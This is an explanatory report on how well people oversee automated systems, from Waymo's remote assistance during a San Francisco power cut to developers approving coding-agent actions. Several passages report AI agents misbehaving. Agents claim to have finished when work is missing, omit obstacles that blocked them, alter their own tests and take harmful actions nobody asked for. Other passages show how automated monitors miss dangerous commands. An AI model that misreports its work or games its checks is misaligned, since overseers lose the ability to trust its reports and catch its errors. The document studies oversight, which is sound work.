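Pooling 70 agents works much better than giving each agent 43 cars of their own, because someone in the pool is nearly always about to finish a request. But the calculation assumes that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely, and an average load can't show whether that is true. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would occupy one shared operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, and warns that these averages don't limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

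### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also describes a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog and added to the congestion.

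Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals had failed by noon, but Waymo reported no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to rise far above normal, responses slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

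Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those 11 hours. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic or the wider congestion rather than dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure matches the number of stops, not cars.

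The timing of the requests mattered more than their total. Seven thousand confirmations of 30 seconds each would take about 58 hours. If they were spread evenly over the 11 hours, they would occupy five or six agents. But if all 829 cars had sent one such request every five minutes, they would have occupied 83 agents, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. These figures are only illustrations, because many crossings needed no confirmation, the 829 cars were not all there at once, and Waymo has not published the number of requests or how many agents were working that evening.

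The stopped cars then created a second queue, on the telephone line that Waymo keeps for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's dispatchers called the line 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks many more went unrecorded because staff were busy. The most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new trips but didn't clear the cars already in the street.

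Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Agents may then need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports him, since signals had been dark for hours before Waymo suspended service. But the cars' design also contributed. Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

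Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that have lost power, and a way to mark a whole region as having a power cut. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain says that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote assistance at those lights. One message to the fleet can therefore replace thousands of separate answers. It also removes a human check at those junctions, so the cars have to make more correct decisions without help.

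The new setting deals with only one cause of simultaneous requests, power cuts. An earthquake could also block roads and damage the mobile network, and cars would then stop for reasons the setting doesn't cover. KQED reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo could not tell the city's supervisors how many extra staff it had hired for surges. As a more general safeguard, Zoox wrote to the senator that it monitors how busy its agents are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This helps most if Zoox acts before a surge, because cars already on the road may still need answers.

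### Staffing ratios

Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the San Francisco power cut showed the need to regulate remote assistance. One way to do this is to set a minimum staffing ratio. China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules, a pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time.

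Waymo's ratio of one agent to 43 vehicles is hard to compare with these much lower figures because the jobs differ. Someone who flies a drone or drives a car remotely can't divide their attention the way someone answering occasional questions can. A ratio is useful only with a description of what the operator has to do and how often.

A strict ratio of vehicles to operators mainly protects against simultaneous requests. If every vehicle requested 30 seconds of help at once, the last one would wait one minute with three vehicles per operator, and about 21 minutes with 43. But at three vehicles per operator, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 operators on duty. If each vehicle made one request per hour, each operator would be busy 2.5% of the time, and people with so little to do are bad at noticing rare failures. A company could instead keep a smaller team with trained reserves on call, and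 limit the number of vehicles on the road to what the team and reserves could handle in a surge.

### Tools that choose which vehicle comes first

Software can sort the queue, but that doesn't reduce the work in it. Suppose ten cars request help at the same time and each needs 30 seconds from one agent. The average wait is 2 minutes 15 seconds in any order. Sorting is still useful, because the agent can help a car blocking an ambulance first instead of leaving it to wait as long as four and a half minutes. Sorting can shorten the average wait only if some requests are quicker than others, or if freeing one car lets others move.

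*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that also checks for problems in cars that have not requested help. Each car sends a short message with the road layout, the objects it has detected and the path it plans to take. A language model then describes the scene, assesses the plan and scores how urgently the car needs an operator. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger. The description is meant to help an operator understand the scene quickly after switching from another car.

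The messages are about 625 times smaller than raw camera images, so a company could check many more cars. In tests, the tool's "intervention failure rate" was 19.9% lower than that of a standard model working from written descriptions. But Peng and colleagues made most of the bad plans by replacing a human driver's path with a different kind of manoeuvre, such as speeding up instead of keeping a steady speed, and real software may fail in less obvious ways. The tool also took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, in which time a car at 30 mph travels 59 metres. That is too slow to prevent most collisions, but the tool might help an operator choose between stationary cars.

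Each car's message, like the simplified drawings on some operators' screens, leaves out anything the car failed to detect, so a dangerous plan can get a low score. An operator who works down from the top of the list may never look at the car with that plan. To find out how often this happens, a company would need its operators to check a random sample of low-scoring cars, using the camera pictures as well as the tool's description.

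## Does a person who reviews an AI system's work catch its mistakes?

Many people who supervise AI systems see only the result, such as a diagnosis, a shortlist of job applicants or a computer program, and decide whether to accept it. This informational distance means that a reviewer can't catch an error that leaves no trace in the result. Reviewers may also miss errors that are plainly visible.

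Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors stops 12 and lets 8 through. If the reviewer also mistakenly rejects 3% of the 980 good outputs, or about 29, then most of the roughly 41 rejected outputs are good. The harm from a mistaken rejection depends on the task. Rewriting a sound paragraph wastes a few minutes, but a good applicant removed from a shortlist loses the chance of a job.

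A more reliable system makes fewer errors, but a reviewer may miss a larger share of them. The next table assumes that the reviewer catches a smaller share as errors become rarer, as happened when people searched pictures for tools that rarely appeared.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share caught (assumed) | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 | 29 |
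| 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 3 | 30 |

The last system is still the best of the three, since only three errors get through. But its reviewer misses three-quarters of the errors and rejects 30 good outputs for each bad one caught. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch would see the number fall from 12 to 4 to 1. It would see the same fall if the system had not improved and the reviewers had stopped paying attention. To tell the difference, it would have to mix in some outputs that it already knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

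### Automation bias

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's answer instead of weighing the evidence themselves. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning.

A person should usually agree with a machine that is right 98% of the time, so agreement is not in itself a bias. To show bias, an experiment has to include advice that is wrong in ways the person could have noticed.

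In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether 27 radiologists would catch wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists graded mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, and each image came with a suggested grade. The researchers had made that grade wrong for 12 of the 40 test images.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
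|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the radiologists had more reason to doubt them than they would at work. However, no patient depended on their answers.

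Training in the use of AI doesn't stop people from missing its mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of them, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done without advice.

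A reviewer may miss bias in an AI system's hiring recommendations because no single decision looks wrong. Kyra Wilson and three colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people in 2025 to pick candidates for various jobs, using applications of similar quality. Without AI advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When a simulated AI system strongly favoured one group, people favoured the same group in up to about 90% of cases. Each recommended candidate was qualified, so the bias was visible only across many choices, and a person who reviews one shortlist at a time doesn't see it.

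### When review helps

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed, and note that operators have caught automated systems' errors in several studies. One example is from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nothing on the screen flagged the error. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Sterz and colleagues call such knowledge "epistemic access" and treat it as a condition of effective oversight.

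Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found little sign of automation bias in three experiments on public decisions in the Netherlands, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. When advice conflicted with other evidence, people were no more likely to follow it from an algorithm than from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. The comparison also does not show whether people defer too much to both kinds of adviser.

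In a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, software sent the mammograms it rated riskiest to two radiologists and most of the others to one, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. False alarms hardly rose, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The trial measured the results of the whole arrangement and did not measure how often radiologists corrected the software. The radiologists could see the original images, and the software mostly pointed them to areas to examine more closely.

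Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. They reported the effects in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect of combining people and AI |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Against people alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
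| Against AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on tasks where the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone. They fell short most clearly on decisions, such as classifying an image. They did better on tasks that involved creating something, though few of the experiments tested those.

The review calculation helps explain the losses. Suppose the reviewer replaces each of the 41 rejected outputs with their own answer. If they get the 12 bad ones right but spoil all 29 good ones, the final count is 37 errors, compared with 20 without a reviewer. Real reviewers would spoil fewer than that, but overruling the system improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the system in the cases they overrule.

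The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. AI probably now does better alone on more tasks. This weakens the case for having a person approve or change every answer, except where the person has information that the system lacks, as the staff in Allegheny County did.

### Reviewing AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human input. Most of what researchers know about reviewing agents comes from programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool use on Anthropic's developer interface in early 2026, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A programmer who uses an agent has to check both the code and what the agent does while writing it, because the agent may delete files or read passwords without leaving any sign in the code.

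For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They configured it beforehand, agreed a plan with it and reviewed the result, often without reading all the code. Some checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was right. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another also read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

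Whether a developer reads every line is therefore a poor measure of how well they review code. The developer who was new to Go could check that the code looked like other Go code, but had little basis for spotting subtle mistakes. These developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so shortcuts in review carried less risk than they would for several days' worth of work.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running commands and reading sensitive files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. A single type was enough to be counted, and approving a routine web request without much thought may be sensible. It is more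 worrying that 21% often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without a close look.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits, so it can't measure how many bad actions they let through.

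### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they act. After dozens of harmless requests, people start to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

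To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The command would not really run, but the testers didn't know that. The same commands also went to an automated check, a model that screens an agent's actions. Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

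| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People blocked 13.6% of the commands and the automated check blocked 89%. People blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. At their overall rate, people would have blocked about 16 of those 116, so the commands that the automated check missed seem to have been harder for people too.

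The test probably understates how well people catch dangerous commands at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, whereas a developer may know that a particular database holds customers' records. Anthropic also sells the product, and the results support its decision to turn the automated check on by default. The software developer Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the automated check is a better safeguard than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Even if people's true catch rate were three times the measured rate, they would have missed most of the commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems personally.

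Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

In Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

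That is a plausible reading, but users don't always interrupt because they've caught a mistake. Their most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The study didn't count the errors that users neither blocked nor interrupted, so it shows how people supervise agents but doesn't measure how well they do it.

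### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work to oversee an agent, but people who rely on agents get less practice at all three and so become less able to oversee them. The paper also describes a feedback loop. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems, so if tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour smooth output over sound work, and errors will become harder to spot.

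The evidence they cite supports parts of this argument better than the whole:

- Endsley and Kiris's route-planning experiment found poorer understanding after automation, but only within a single session.
- The fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study probably wasn't a lasting loss of skill.
- In a 2025 survey of 666 people by Michael Gerlich, heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking. A survey can't show which came first.
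- Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used ChatGPT. Less activity during an easier task is not the same as a lasting loss of ability, and only 18 people returned for the session in which the groups swapped methods.

None of these studies measured how many errors people overseeing agents caught over several months. Anthropic's test comes closer. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports the claim that attention declines during the job, but it doesn't show whether a night's sleep would restore it. Some of the drop may also be because the testers who reached 50 requests tended to be the ones who clicked fastest.

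Delegation seems a more likely cause of fading skill than oversight itself, as the experiments with student programmers suggested, and the stream of approval requests is a more likely cause of fading attention. A developer who reads an agent's code closely gets some practice in reading code and finding errors, while one who hands over the work and glances at the result gets almost none.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a plan already under way, which takes more effort to follow. The distinction is fair, but the rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that some people are adapting, so the decline Mitchell and colleagues predict isn't inevitable.

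### More work and shorter reports

The amount of work behind each AI result is growing quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A reviewer who receives the result of a 27-hour task has more than three days of skilled work to check, with an even chance that the model has failed.

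In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent one hour a day checking code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to check 45 times as much with the same care. Lines of code are a crude measure of work, but no plausible correction would reduce that to a working day. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. One developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) had gone from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000.

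Reviewers therefore depend more on an agent's own account of what it did, and that account can be incomplete. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the company's newest models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI has added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

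An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. For example, an agent might have to update the prices in three files but be unable to find the third. If it reports that it updated all three, a reviewer can open the third file and see the mistake. If it reports only that it updated the prices, a reviewer who doesn't know how many files there should be won't know to look for a third. The reviewer would need the agent's log or an independent list of the files.

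Developers are aware of the problem. *Hedwig*, a 2026 paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users and found that 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

### Tests and AI reviewers

Programmers don't read the machine code that a compiler produces, because compilers have proved reliable and tests catch most of what goes wrong. Perhaps they could treat AI-written code the same way. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed thought that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured exactly what the product manager or designer wanted.

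Automated checking already works well for some purposes. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in software, and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. Developers also have AI agents check each other's work. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), one developer has Claude write a plan and Codex criticise it, and the two go back and forth until they agree.

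Coding agents are only partly comparable to compilers, which translate exact instructions. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out that a coding agent has to infer what the user left unsaid and may change its own tests.

Two AI systems may also agree because they make the same mistake. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this:

shared failure = share missed of the builder's own errors ÷ share missed of errors from elsewhere

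A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer's failures are unrelated to the builder's. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of errors that people have planted, but 40% of those made by the model whose work it reviews. The ratio is then 4. Of the 20 errors in the opening example, the reviewer would miss 8, not the 2 expected from the test with planted errors. It would do no better than the human reviewer who caught 60%.

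There is some evidence that separately produced work can contain the same mistakes. In a well-known experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 programs written separately by people often failed on the same inputs. Ghanem cites two studies from 2026 that repeated the experiment with coding agents and found substantial shared failure. He acknowledges that nobody has yet measured shared failure across AI systems that write, defend and attack the same software. Reviewers built on a different model can help, and so can conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs for the kinds of error they cover. Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw the suggested grade before they gave their own, and many repeated its errors.

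Ghanem leaves three jobs to people: deciding what the system is supposed to do, answering for the result, and stopping it as a last resort. The case for the first is strong because a test can check only what somebody thought to specify, so software can pass every test and still do something its users never wanted. People also seem well suited to this job, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions. Models remain weaker where success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

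Better checking software doesn't remove a person's legal and moral responsibility for the result. Stopping a system takes little skill, but the person needs a source other than the agents to learn that something is wrong. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept or audited logs of what their agents did. A customer may be the first person to notice a missing file if the agent's report doesn't mention it, no test covers it, and the AI reviewer makes the same assumption as the agent.

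## What keeps a distant operator able to step in?

An organisation that relies on people to catch failures can change what those people see, how much of the work they do, how long their shifts last and how it tests them. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) helps to show which of these changes a particular post needs. It separates the task layer, made up of the AI system, its users and their workplace, from the oversight layer, made up of the people who watch over the task and their own tools and rules. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor the effect. Monitoring has three preconditions and intervention has two, and the last column of the table lists the measures that mainly serve each one.

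| Precondition | What it requires | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Signs of trouble reach the operator in time | Better displays |
| Information detection | The operator notices them | Planted faults, attention monitoring, breaks |
| Information interpretation | The operator understands what they mean | Confidence displays, explanations, judging first |
| Oversight capability | The operator has the authority, skill, awareness and will to act | A share of the task, practice, job design |
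| Intervention feasibility | Some action can still help | Safe stopping, delays, ways to undo |

The operator can rescue a failing system only when all five conditions hold. If each condition holds in 90% of the failures where the earlier ones held, the operator rescues the system in only 59% of failures (0.9⁵). If there is never time to act, the operator rescues it in none, however good the display is. It is therefore worth finding the weakest condition before spending money on the others.

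Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the researchers found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers did not measure whether overseers caught more errors after an organisation had filled in the template.

### Displays for seeing, predicting and directing

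*Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) sets three aims for machines that work with people. *Observability*, a broader term here than in control engineering, means that the machine shows its partners its condition and its information about the task and surroundings. *Predictability* means that people can rely on its next actions when they plan their own. *Directability* means that they can influence what it does through commands, suggestions or warnings.

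To be able to step in, a remote operator of a car might need a display of the objects the car has detected, a line showing the path it is about to take, and a way to tell it to wait. With only the display and the path line, the operator could see the car about to turn into a closed road but could not stop it.

Johnson et al. cite a 2007 field study of scientists who remotely directed a robot in a desert. Because the scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, they struggled to work out what had gone wrong and often did not know why it had made a decision. The study identifies a need for a better display but doesn't measure how much one would have helped. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested this more directly in 2016, when people chose between plans that software proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. People accepted good plans and rejected bad ones more reliably when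 the display also showed the software's reasoning and predicted outcome, and their workload did not rise.

The main cost is clutter. Johnson et al. recommend enough of each quality for the job, not as much as possible.

### Planting faults

Airports have a well-developed way to keep people alert to rare events. Threat image projection inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener finds out afterwards that it was a test. People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they look at fewer objects in each image, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports. Planted images make targets more common, give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and provide a score. Under European Union rules, screeners who score too low have to retrain and pass a test before they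 return to screening.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the threat items projected into X-ray images. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. About a third had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags.

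The 88% therefore probably overstates the share of real, carefully hidden weapons that screeners would find, and some screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, which seems right, because real threats are too rare to show which screeners miss them. For the same reason, nobody can directly measure how much the planted images improve detection of real threats.

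The method has two other drawbacks. People who expect more targets also raise more false alarms, so more passengers have to open their bags. Scoring a screener fairly takes many tests. If a screener catches 88% of 50 planted items, the score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and it takes about 400 items to reduce that to three.

### Monitoring the driver's attention

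Some cars check whether the driver is ready to take over. Older systems measure small forces on the steering wheel, while newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car warns them, then warns them more strongly, and may eventually slow down.

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The institute also published a study of 14 people who drove over 12,000 miles in a month with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. The drivers learned to satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel within a few seconds, which usually stopped the warnings from escalating, and many carried on with what they had been doing.

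Driver monitoring that uses a camera is harder to fool than monitoring that relies on the steering wheel. When the American Automobile Association compared the two types in 2022, cars with cameras warned distracted drivers about 50 seconds sooner, although testers managed to fool both. The European Union has required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026.

Better sensors may not be enough. Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings. Four months later, after further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked. A camera can confirm only where someone is looking, and people in Endsley and Kiris's route-planning experiment saw the facts without understanding them. Monitoring attention is well worth doing to deal with drivers who are reading a phone, but it doesn't show that a driver looking at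 the road is ready to take over. In a control room, it would also mean filming employees' faces all day.

### Confidence, explanations and judging first

An operator who notices a warning still has to decide whether to believe it. Showing how confident the system is can help. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots in a simulator a program that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw its confidence updated continually had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But in a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, in which people predicted strangers' incomes, confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the AI but didn't make the final answers more accurate. People had little information about incomes that the AI lacked, so they couldn't give better answers when its confidence was low.

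Explanations can make people less likely to reject an AI's wrong answers. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Gaube and colleagues cite similar results from hiring and conclude that explanations don't guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

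In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported experiments in which an AI system suggested routes through mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. People can quickly check a highlighted route against the walls, but a paragraph about why a job applicant seems reliable gives them nothing to check it against and may only make the recommendation more persuasive. A useful explanation for an operator would therefore point to evidence outside the system's own account, such as the part of the video it classified as flashing lights.

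Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Together, these three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and mainly those who enjoy demanding thought benefited.

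Judging first can also make people too attached to their own answers. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional finding were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) calls accepting wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse". Judging first can reduce misuse but increase disuse, and it can take longer. It is most useful when wrong approvals do much more harm than wrong refusals and the person has independent evidence to judge from.

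### Handing back part of the task

A designer can also leave the operator some of the work. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen. They compared ten ways to divide monitoring, planning, choosing and acting between the student and a computer. Three times in each ten-minute failure trial, the automation stopped and the student worked by hand for a minute.

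When the computer failed, students recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves, one box at a time. They recovered worst if they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process, probably because they were thinking about future boxes at that moment. However, they understood the state of the task better when the computer chose the strategy or helped to choose it, which left them more time to look. Because the best arrangement for understanding was not the best for recovery, the advice to "keep people involved" is too vague to guide a design.

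Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic task. For half the students, automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height and left them to decide whether to act; for the rest, it resolved the conflicts itself. Both kinds of automation missed six of 30 conflicts. The two groups caught similar shares of those six, but the students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to do so. An aircraft at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the minimum separation was five. Highlighting also led to more false alarms.

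In the other experiment from the same university, people with only the highlighting missed the automation's failure much more often. The automation failed only once there, whereas the students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment faced six failures in 90 minutes and had good reason to keep checking. The benefit of a partial aid may depend on people having seen it fail, which is another reason to plant faults. The benefit may also be smaller for experts, since Jamieson and Skraaning found no harm from more automation in trained power plant crews.

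Adaptive automation changes how work is divided between people and machines during a job. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people perform several tasks while a program monitored the engine gauges. In the first 40 minutes, everyone missed most of the program's failures. Some people then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes, either at a set time or because their detection had been poor. When the program took over again, they detected more failures than people who had used it throughout. Manual periods this short take little of an operator's time, and they also provide practice.

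Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation. On average, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety measures, such as noticing critical events, by about 0.30. A typical person with adaptive automation therefore did better on the safety measures than about 62% of people without it. The true safety effect could be very small, since its confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.55. The comparison groups also mixed people who had fixed automation with people who had none, so some of the gain may come from automation in general.

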